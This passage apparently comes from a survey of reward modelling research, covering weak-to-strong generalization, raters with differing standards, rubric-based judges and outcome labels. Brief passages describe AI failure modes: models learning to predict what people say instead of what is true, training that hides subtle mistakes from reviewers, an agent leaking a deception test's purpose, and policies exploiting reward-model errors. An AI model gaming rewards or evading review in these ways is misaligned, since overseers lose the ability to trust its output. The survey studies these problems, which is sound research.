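The comparison is harder to interpret when the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, as they did for the models that learned to predict journal tiers. Suppose the source mislabels a fifth of the pairs and a model reproduces its labels perfectly. The model scores 100% on the test but is right only 80% of the time. An expert who is right 90% of the time, whether or not the source is, agrees with the source on 90% of the pairs it labels correctly and 10% of the pairs it mislabels, so she scores 74%. The model appears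 to beat her by 26 points, although she is the better judge.

Beating an expert vote on such a test shows that the model predicts the source's labels better than the experts do. To show that it also judges better, researchers would need test labels that don't share the source's errors, such as verdicts from people with much more time and better tools.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

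Averaging cannot remove a shared error, but a pretrained model might already know enough to resist it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of human raters. They first trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples. A much more capable model, the student, learned from those imperfect labels. They trained another copy of the capable model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and calculated how much of the gap the student had recovered:

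$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Students did much worse on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This result bears most directly on reward models, and it suggests that a reward model may stay close to its raters' level even when it could do much better.

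Burns and colleagues improved results on language tasks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked consistently across all tasks. On the reward-modelling task, further training without labels helped, but the students still fell far short of the ceiling.

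The students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. With unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. On the reward-modelling task, students much stronger than their supervisors often improved and then got worse within a single pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels.

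Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, perhaps because a large model has difficulty imitating a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes could be easier to imitate, since future models will probably represent human behaviour well and may learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. Pretraining may also have made the experiments too easy, because the students' pretraining data already included text by people who could do the tasks well. They suggested that future work could use human supervisors with limited knowledge, such as third graders.

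### Which errors a student inherits

Later theoretical work has tried to explain when a student improves on its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a framework from 2024 in which improvement occurs when the student is unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a related result:

$$\text{student's error} \leq \text{supervisor's error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon)$$

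The misfit measures how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.10 and the remainder 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.22. Disagreement with the supervisor indicates a lower error only under the theory's assumptions, which often include that the student can represent the correct answer. Otherwise, the student might disagree because it has made a different mistake.

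Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the simplest case exactly. They measure error as a squared distance and divide the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student inherits the first and filters out the second, so

$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{inherited part},$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels. Suppose that $A$ is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5. If the student can represent only 1 unit of that error, its own error is 3, and it improves on the supervisor. If it can represent 4 units, its error is 6, and it does worse. Two supervisors can therefore be equally accurate but have very different effects on a student.

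If this result carries over to reward models, it is discouraging. A reward model can probably inherit its raters' shared errors, because these often depend on features that pretrained models represent well, such as fluency. A small model's errors may be more irregular and easier for a student to filter out. The exact formula applies only to students that learn in a simple linear way, so it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

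Li and Cai also prove that comparing supervisors with one another cannot reveal an error they all share, though correct labels can. If the aim is only to decide how much to trust each supervisor, the number of correct labels needed depends on how the supervisors' effects on the student differ, not on the size of the student's representation. For developers with several groups of raters, this suggests that a small set of pairs with known answers could be more useful than many extra votes.

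Other results show how much the conditions matter. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that a student's error can scale as the square of its supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. This holds for one kind of simple network and target, and they also identify conditions in which the student doesn't improve at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes one situation in which more labels from the supervisor help, and another in which the student improves only with an intermediate number of labels.

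*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on a weaker model's labels still do worse than models trained on correct ones. Confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when the student then has to judge unfamiliar material. The paper frames the problem as deciding which labels to trust. That is difficult when human raters share an error, because they may all agree on the wrong label.

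### Tasks on which human judgement is flawed

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, considers work on which people make such errors without noticing. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define how a bus looks. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's main examples come from alignment research, where someone has to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about how a more advanced model will behave.

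Bowkis and colleagues support the claim with the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence. Experiments eventually corrected this error, as they have many others. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't safely rely on this process, because they might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. Fields such as psychology, whose hypotheses are harder to verify, have been slower to correct errors.

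Training a model for human approval can also make its mistakes harder to find. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of obvious mistakes but only 10% of subtle ones. Training then penalises an obvious mistake nine times as often as a subtle one, so subtle mistakes will make up a growing share of those that remain. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for deceptive behaviour a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

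Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Ten papers may each give evidence that a system is safe but rely on the same assumption. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being false and the conclusion fails without it, the ten papers together cannot justify more than 90% confidence, just as extra votes could not take the raters above 80%.

One remedy is to train a system on easier tasks and hope that it generalises to harder ones. For instance, a system might practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests in order to learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The two tasks seem to need similar knowledge. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system may only learn to predict their results. Nobody can directly check whether it has learned the harder task, because people can't reliably judge performance on it.

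Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that feedback on similar tasks explains this better than training on checkable tasks alone, because people can supervise writing reliably. Still, the reward models that did badly on creative writing show that a particular reward model can fail to learn judgements that people make well.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people supervise work they could not judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person may only have to settle the one point that decides the dispute. Other methods divide a question into parts that are easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these methods solve the whole problem. Experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how relevant an experiment is, though dividing the question helps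 if each part is easier than the whole. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

The argument is persuasive about the risk but doesn't establish how often expert judgement fails in this way. The researchers propose tests that could help measure this, using questions that are hard for most people but easy for specialists. A reward model could be trained on non-specialists' comparisons and tested against specialists' labels. Unlike the experiments that used small models as supervisors, this would show whether a reward model can learn to avoid errors that people make.

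### Raters with different standards

Raters can also disagree when none of them is mistaken. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when the labels depend on "hidden context", which is information missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is.

In their example, students use a chatbot for advice on applying to college, and 80% of them come from high-income families. The chatbot can include information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose leaving it out is worth 1 unit to each high-income student, while including it is worth 10 units to each low-income student. Averaged over all students, including it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units and leaving it out 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units. Yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so a reward model learns to prefer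 answers without it. The comparisons show which answer each student preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

With more than two outputs, the reward model doesn't necessarily follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks outputs by their Borda count, named after a voting rule, if every pair of outputs is equally common in the data and the model can give each output any score. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the alternatives:

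$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a > b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of outputs, and a comparison of an output with itself counts as one half. That half is the same for every output, so the order depends only on how each output compares with the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three essays A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Essay | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average against the others |
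|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer essay A to essay B, but the reward model gives B the highest score because B always beats essay C. The fitted scores imply that A would beat B only 42% of the time. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first. The choice of exemplars can therefore change which of two essays the model prefers, even if every rater is consistent and labels are unlimited.

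Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters differ only by random noise that affects every output in the same way, a reward model usually ranks outputs by their average value to the raters. They also proved that when raters have different standards, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Ranking by average value isn't always the best goal, because it can give a small group with extreme preferences too much influence.

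The test of this effect used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which half of the labels record which answer was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. It measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
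| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had learned a compromise that neither set of instructions described. The researchers then trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range can indicate that raters used different standards. When one of these models judged answers by the low end of their ranges, it preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. The method reduced the conflict without using information about which instructions had produced each label.

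### Learning one scientist's taste

Another approach is to learn each rater's standard separately. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals. Each made 15 comparisons for training and ten for testing. Fifteen comparisons are too few to train a reward model from nothing, so a language model first rated every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, importance and depth. A proposal's score combined these ratings:

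$$U = w \cdot x + \text{adjustments from conditional rules}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the difference between two proposals' ratings and $w$ contains the weight of each criterion. The initial weights came from comparisons that language models judged with knowledge of how the research turned out. The method then adjusted the weights to fit each researcher's choices and added rules for cases the weights could not explain.

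The final models scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best alternative method. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose correctly in both orders, and pairs on which the researcher was more confident counted for more. Most of the success came before the models learned individual taste, since the shared model scored 0.680 without having seen any of the researchers' choices. Adjusting the weights left the score at 0.679, and the rules raised it to 0.693, a total gain equivalent to about one more correct pair out of the 70 tested. With a smaller language model, the score rose from 0.538 to 0.613 over the 15 comparisons, but it had reached 0.648 after 13.

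The better evidence for individual standards is that two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs. A reward model that gives each proposal one score can match only one of them on each such pair, however good its data. A model personalized to each researcher could, in principle, match both. But a few comparisons are not enough to tell whether an unusual choice reflects a researcher's standard or carelessness. Asking the same researchers to judge some pairs again would help distinguish the two.

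### Labels from later outcomes

Developers can also avoid raters' verdicts by waiting to see which option worked. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, did this with the records of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks step by step. They looked for forks, points at which an agent could go in two directions. Some forks came from pairs of attempts at the same task that began alike and then diverged, with one succeeding and the other failing. Others came from a single attempt in which the agent abandoned one approach and later succeeded with another. The label is the direction $c_i$ that led to the better outcome:

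$$y = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,2\}} U(E_i)$$

$E_i$ is the later evidence, such as test results, and $U$ turns it into a score. The model under test receives the task, the work up to the fork and the two directions, but nothing that happened afterwards.

The researchers found 4,657 possible forks in software engineering and machine-learning research, and kept 502. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of 14 models, at 59.7%. As in the citation test, the model had to choose correctly in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Average accuracy was 62.3% when the work before the fork contained a decisive fact, but 21.0% when the choice could be justified only after substantial further work. More reasoning made almost no difference in the two models tested.

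In training, a version of Qwen3.6-27B learned from the reasoning of a copy of itself that knew the better direction. This raised its accuracy on forks from unfamiliar engineering tasks from 30.0% to 47.9%. Part of the gain may reflect more usable answers. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, and when each order counted separately, the original model was right only 42.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The trained model's advice also raised another agent's success rate on 41 unfamiliar tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. But the advice concerned forks that the researchers had found in earlier attempts at those same tasks, and an agent starting a new project would not know where the important choices were.

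Outcome labels can correct an error that every expert shares, because a program may pass its tests even if the experts all expected it to fail. The labels can still be wrong by chance. Suppose the better direction succeeds 70% of the time and the worse one 50%. Only the better one succeeds in 35% of pairs of attempts, and only the worse one in 15%. If researchers keep only pairs with opposite outcomes, 30% of the labels will favour the worse direction. These errors are mostly random, so more forks can average them out.

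To remove doubtful labels, Pan and colleagues kept a fork only if several language models, shown the full record, all agreed with its label. Two people then reviewed 100 of the forks after seeing summaries of what had happened. Of their 200 judgements, 170 agreed with the label, 2 disagreed, and 28 expressed no clear preference. This supports the labels, but the filter relies on the models' judgement. If the models all make the same mistake about why an attempt failed, the filter may remove the forks that would correct it.

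Outcome labels also depend on which outcome is chosen. Pan and colleagues give the example of a clean program and a hasty one that pass the same tests, where the clean one is better only when someone has to change it later. Tests at the end of a single task would miss that advantage. Citations come later, but they depend on what other researchers think, so they can reproduce a whole field's mistakes. Most philosophical arguments have no test result, and the only later outcome that could be used as a label is usually what other philosophers come to think of them.

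## Whether written criteria improve on comparisons alone

When no later outcome can provide a better label, developers can still add written information to comparisons. They can ask raters for their reasons, give the reward model a list of criteria, or have a language model infer from the labels which criteria the raters seem to have followed. The last option requires no more work from the raters.

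### Recovering principles from labelled pairs

In constitutional AI, a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this procedure by starting with labelled comparisons and searching for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce the labels.

In this method, a language model first looks at each labelled comparison separately and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons, and either picks an output or marks the principle as irrelevant. The method discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by correct votes minus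 incorrect votes. Suppose that in 100 pairs, one principle gives 26 correct votes and 14 incorrect ones, and another gives 9 correct and 1 incorrect. The first scores 12 and the second scores 8, so the less reliable principle ranks higher because it applies more often. A short list will therefore tend to leave out considerations that matter a lot in a few cases.

Findeis and colleagues derived constitutions from 65 human-labelled pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the labels, so a constitution could hardly help, and agreement was slightly lower with one. They then reversed all the labels. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one, so the principles contained information, but reversing GPT-4o's original verdicts would have matched about 73%. Deriving the constitution from 324 pairs did not help, and agreement was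 61%. A reward model fine-tuned on the same few pairs did worse than the constitution, though Findeis and colleagues thought one trained on much more data might do better.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, added a check at the start. After writing criteria for a pair, the language model has to judge the pair by them. If it picks the wrong output, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. The method then selects a varied set from all the criteria by maximising a quantity called the coding rate:

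$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^\top E\Big)$$

The columns of $E$ are embeddings of the criteria, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant set to 0.5. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a criterion with the same meaning leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated one raises it to 1.10. The search stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. The researchers organised these under five headings.

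| Judge | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no criteria | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, five labelled pairs in the prompt | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, principles from Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, criteria from 70 pairs | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, criteria from 70 pairs | 88.9% |
| Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 82.0% |
| Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9% |

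Xie and colleagues emphasise that 70 pairs were enough to beat a Skywork model trained on 26 million. But Qwen3-8B was about as good as that model before it received any criteria, and the criteria added only 2.8 points. The other Skywork model did better than every judge with criteria, including Claude. Written criteria did work better than putting labelled pairs in the prompt, since five examples made the judge worse and criteria derived from examples made it better.

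Xie and colleagues also conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences, because new pairs soon stopped adding to their measure. However, that measure tracks the variety of the sentences a language model writes, so it would also level off if the rest of the standard could not be put into words.

### Criteria as an input

If the developer already knows the criteria, the reward model can take them as an input. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and trained a generative reward model to rank outputs by whichever principle it received. In one example, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. Under a principle that favours humour or gentle teasing, a joking refusal that suggests legal alternatives ranks above a plain refusal. A different principle could reverse the order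 without new comparisons.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that rubrics also improved the accuracy of ordinary judges of every size, and helped small ones most. Rubrics written with access to a reference answer worked better than those written without one, so a rubric's value depends partly on what its writer knows.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its criteria from feedback people had written about individual answers. A language model turned each piece of feedback into yes-or-no judgements on named principles, such as "code readability: no", and quoted the words that supported each one. The researchers dropped principles that an answer only partly met, and kept only those that all of the answer's annotators had named in similar terms. This left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million judgements, or 33,000 after merging the annotators' versions. The filtering made the labels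 more reliable, but also removed anything that only one annotator had noticed or managed to express.

They then trained a scalar model to answer yes or no when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 returns a reward of 1.39. They compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers, using RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that mainly test whether a reward model prefers correct answers.

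| Scalar reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Trained on one principle, helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained on many principles | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Trained on many principles, tested with accuracy only | 81.9% | 70.9% |

The yes-or-no format accounts for little of the improvement, since a model trained on helpfulness alone was only slightly better than the Bradley–Terry model. Training on many named principles helped more, but the researchers gave that model an advantage in the test by supplying the principle that best described each category of question. When they supplied accuracy as the principle for every category instead, the model lost most of its lead on JudgeBench.

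The named principles seemed to reduce reliance on style. In RM-Bench's hardest condition, the model with many principles scored 80.5% and the Bradley–Terry model 64.2%. In the easiest condition, where the better answer also looks better, the Bradley–Terry model led by 89.2% to 85.5%, as one would expect if it relied more on style.

Wang and colleagues also built PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs of answers in which all three annotators agreed that one answer met a named principle and the other did not. Their scalar model scored 91.6% when given the principle, but the Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5% without it. Answers that are clear or free of repetition are usually better in general, so this benchmark rarely tests whether a model can follow a principle that conflicts with its usual preferences. RewardAnything, which also takes criteria as input, scored 73.5%. Its choices on JudgeBench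 still depended on position: it was correct 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

### Reasons attached to labels

A reason can show which difference between two outputs mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube was always the same colour. The label marked the attempt that used the larger cube as the better one, and the reason given was "the cube is larger".

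Their method, ReCouPLe, represents the reason as a direction $\psi$ and splits the model's representation of each attempt, $\phi$, into a part along that direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The part along the reason and the remainder both contribute to the reward. Training pushes the part along the reason to predict the choice by itself. The stricter of two versions also penalises the squared difference between the remainder's contributions to the two attempts' rewards.

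The earlier example with quality and length shows why a written reason could help. When the better essay is ahead by 1 unit of each, any weights that add up to 1 fit the label equally well, so the label alone can't separate quality from length. Suppose the rater adds "because it is better argued", and the model represents quality along the direction for that reason and length outside it. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 now have a penalty of 0.5² = 0.25. The penalty disappears only if length has no weight, so only putting all the weight on quality fits the label without a penalty.

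When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours in the picking task, a model trained on two tasks without reasons chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the stricter version of ReCouPLe, which was trained with reasons. The stricter version reached 78% when only a quarter of the training pairs had reasons. Using sixteen phrasings of the reason worked slightly better than using one.

The reasons were not enough by themselves, because the model also had to learn what "larger" referred to. In a single task, it could have satisfied the formula by representing colour along that direction. Only size fitted both tasks, because they had the same reason but the larger cube was red in one and blue in the other, so written reasons still depend on varied examples.

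A program supplied all these reasons, and they were always true. People's reasons may be incomplete, as Polanyi argued, and penalizing everything outside the stated reason would then also suppress tacit criteria. The milder version of ReCouPLe requires only that the stated reason explain more of the choice than everything else does. In another test, several reasons applied and the misleading cue was the background colour. After the colours were swapped, the milder version scored 79% on one task, compared with 71% for the stricter version and 37% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons.

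### One pair and one rubric

A rubric's limits are easiest to see when people have a clear preference. Suppose raters compare two condolence notes to a colleague whose father has died. Note A is kind but uses stock phrases. Note B recalls how her father taught her to mend bicycles, and how she later fixed half the office's. The raters prefer B. The rubric starts with four criteria, each worth one point.

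| Criterion | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the death | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expresses sympathy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offers help | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids advice about grieving | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score on these four** | **4** | **3** | **4** |
| Mentions something particular about the father (two points) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score on all five** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

With four criteria, note A scores higher than note B. The raters prefer B because it is about this particular man, so the developer adds a fifth criterion worth two points. B now wins by 5 to 4. A policy then writes note C, which lists the father's job, home town and hobby in a flat sentence and meets every criterion. The raters still prefer B. No choice of positive weights can put B ahead of C, because C meets every criterion that B meets and one more.

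The developer could add the criterion "the details should feel chosen, not listed", but only a judge who can already recognise this could apply it. More concrete criteria avoid this problem when they suit the task. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that verdicts based on hard rules were more accurate than those based on broader principles. With one method of generating rubrics, 28% of the principle scores for rejected answers were at least 80 out of 100, and with another, 19% were.

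### What the criteria leave out

A rubric recovered from labels can capture only the part of the standard that a language model can put into words. The natural way to measure what the rubric misses is to compare the accuracy of a judge that uses only the rubric with that of a model trained on the same labels. The Skywork comparison does not measure this, because the Skywork models and the rubrics came from different labels.

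Some methods also discard the pairs that would reveal the difference. *OpenRubrics* (2025) keeps a rubric only if a language model using it agrees with the human label. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar check to image comparisons, and about 72% of the written explanations passed. Many of the others were probably mistaken or too vague, but some may have failed because the rater's preference was hard to put into words. Training only on explanations that pass makes preferences look easier to explain than they are.

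Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured the difference on 42 tasks in seven fields, including fiction, mathematics and academic research. Their labels came from real decisions, such as which papers won prizes and which stories received the most upvotes. Language models proposed criteria for each task and then scored the texts by them. The researchers trained one model on these scores and another on the scores and the full text, using the same labels. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is

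$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

For upvotes on stories, the AUC was 0.665 with criteria alone and 0.792 with the full text, so the criteria captured 0.165/0.292 = 57%.

| What decided the label | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|
| Upvotes on stories | 57% |
| Citations of papers | 58% |
| Acceptance of papers | 61% |
| Prizes for papers | 64% |
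| Upvotes on jokes | about 85% |
| Selection of stories for best-of lists | no measurable gap |

The gap could simply mean that the researchers had missed some criteria. To estimate how much, they used the gain $G$ from the last round of proposals and the fraction $\mu$ of those proposals that were new:

$$\text{value of missing criteria} \lesssim G\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If the last round raised the AUC by 0.01 and a fifth of the proposals were new, the missing criteria would add about 0.0025. This assumes the most valuable criteria tend to appear first. For the stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated it would level off at 0.668. Better judges and more flexible ways of combining the scores did not close the gap either.

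Surface cues could also explain the full-text model's advantage. When the researchers adjusted for about 70 suspected cues, the model's AUC on the stories fell from 0.79 towards 0.73, so cues explained part of the gap. The researchers estimate that the criteria do not account for 34% to 43% of the predictable preference on this task.

This remainder may not be tacit knowledge, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim it is. Two people examined texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, and often found clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities have names, but a language model may not be able to tell that an idea is new without knowing what else people have written. The full model had learned from thousands of texts in the same field. In addition, language models wrote all the criteria, and experts might write better ones.

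Written criteria captured more of experts' selections than of community votes, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people making each decision. Written criteria may therefore lose less when a few careful raters supply the labels than when the labels are citations or upvotes. But experts' selections were also often the hardest for any of the models to predict.

### Reasoning and direct scoring

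If words don't capture all of a standard, a model that must write out its reasoning might judge worse than one that scores directly. The results conflict. A reasoning model did best on creative writing, but at naming a journal's tier, models trained to answer directly did better than those trained to reason first. On philosophical arguments, extended reasoning made little difference to 2025 models, but reasoning helped later ones.

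*RLBFF* also reports conflicting results within a single project. A generative version of the model with many principles scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, higher than the scalar version on both, but its 83.8% on PrincipleBench was below every scalar model in the comparison. The two versions started from different language models, so reasoning may not explain these differences. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies train reasoning models mainly on problems with correct answers, which leads these models to look for errors and neglect qualities such as clarity.

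This could explain some of the other results. A philosophical critique may depend on a misread premise, which a model can find by working through the argument. But a model can't work out by reasoning how management journals separate "strong" from "fair" if it hasn't learned their habits. Creative writing doesn't fit this explanation, since finding errors should not help much with texts that a filter has already checked for them.

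The amount of tacit knowledge in each field also cannot explain the results by itself. Spangher and colleagues found the largest gaps between the criteria and the full model in creative writing and peer review, which suggests that both depend heavily on tacit standards. Yet the best reasoning model did not struggle with creative writing. The source of the labels may matter more. The writing raters had trained together on a rubric, so their verdicts probably followed criteria that people can state, whereas journal tiers reflect the decisions of many editors and reviewers who never agreed on a common rubric.

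Model size has some effect, since reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 more than it helped a smaller model on philosophical critiques. But reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 on research pitches, so a capable model is not enough. The amount of training may also matter, because direct fine-tuning gives the model the right answer for every example, while reinforcement learning only rewards the better of the answers the model produces. The evidence best fits the view that reasoning helps when it can uncover a specific fact or flaw, and adds little when the label depends on conventions that the model has to learn from examples. Creative writing is an exception, though only one of the reasoning models did well on it.

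### Correction at some cost in accuracy

Written criteria may be worth having even if they make a judge less accurate, because people can inspect and change them. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It predicted about 57% of choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, and applied to nearly every pair. Some constitutions derived from another dataset also included an instruction to prefer verbose answers. A developer can delete such an instruction from a constitution but not from a scalar reward model.

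Xie and colleagues provide some evidence that readable criteria can produce better training labels. They trained a policy on comparisons labeled with their rubric. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares chatbots' answers, the policy won 57.0% of the time after adjustment for style, compared with 50.3% for a policy trained with Skywork's labels. Without the adjustment, the Skywork policy was slightly ahead. The comparison is imperfect because another research team produced the Skywork result.

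Criteria that look sensible can still misdescribe what raters wanted or lead a judge to the wrong verdict. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of criteria may reproduce the same labels equally well, and that none of them necessarily describes what the raters had in mind. For each of 5,000 comparisons, *C2* (2026) looked for one rubric that would help a judge and one that would mislead it. It found both for 93% of the comparisons with one model and 98% with another.

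Editing a criterion also works only if the judge follows it. The constitutions that raised GPT-4o's agreement with reversed labels to 66% did not raise GPT-3.5-Turbo's above chance, evidently because that model's own preferences outweighed the instructions.

A more basic objection is that an output can meet every criterion in a rubric and still miss the point, as note C did. Fixed weights make this worse, because an output can offset a serious fault with points from other criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports that fixed weighted sums give developers more control but can be brittle, and that a less rigid way of using the rubric worked better. A judge that weighs the criteria case by case might mark note C down, but its developers would again be relying on a judgement they cannot inspect.

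The accuracy lost by using written criteria alone depends on the task. Spangher and colleagues tested how often each model's top choice from a group of texts matched the one people had chosen. The full model's success rate was higher than the criteria-only model's by 17 percentage points for citations and 6 points for upvotes on stories. When the two models disagreed about citations, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. A developer who wants to predict citations would therefore lose a lot of accuracy by using criteria alone, but one who cares about the quality of the research might accept the loss, since some of what the criteria miss may be popularity. Asking experts to read the papers on which the models disagree would help show whether the criteria miss popularity or quality.

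## Whether a learned standard holds up when a model is trained against it

A reward model that predicts people's choices accurately, with or without written criteria, can still be a poor guide for training. Its accuracy on held-out pairs is an average over the kinds of output those pairs contain. A policy earns more reward by producing outputs that the reward model overrates, so scoring errors that were rare on the held-out pairs can become common during training.

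Suppose a reward model judges essays perfectly, except that it gives a very high score to one bad essay in a thousand. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an essay, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. If a developer samples 16 essays and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of getting one of these bad essays is 1.6%. With 1,000 samples, it is 63%.

### Accuracy and the results of training

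*RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models whose accuracy on its benchmark ranges from 55.5% to 68.5%. Policies trained against them with reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the highest-scoring policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not always produce stronger policies.

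Reward models with similar accuracy can also have different effects on the policies trained against them. *R-Align* (2026) describes two generative reward models that did about equally well on three benchmarks. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each, and the reward rose steadily both times. One policy kept improving, while the other's average score on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

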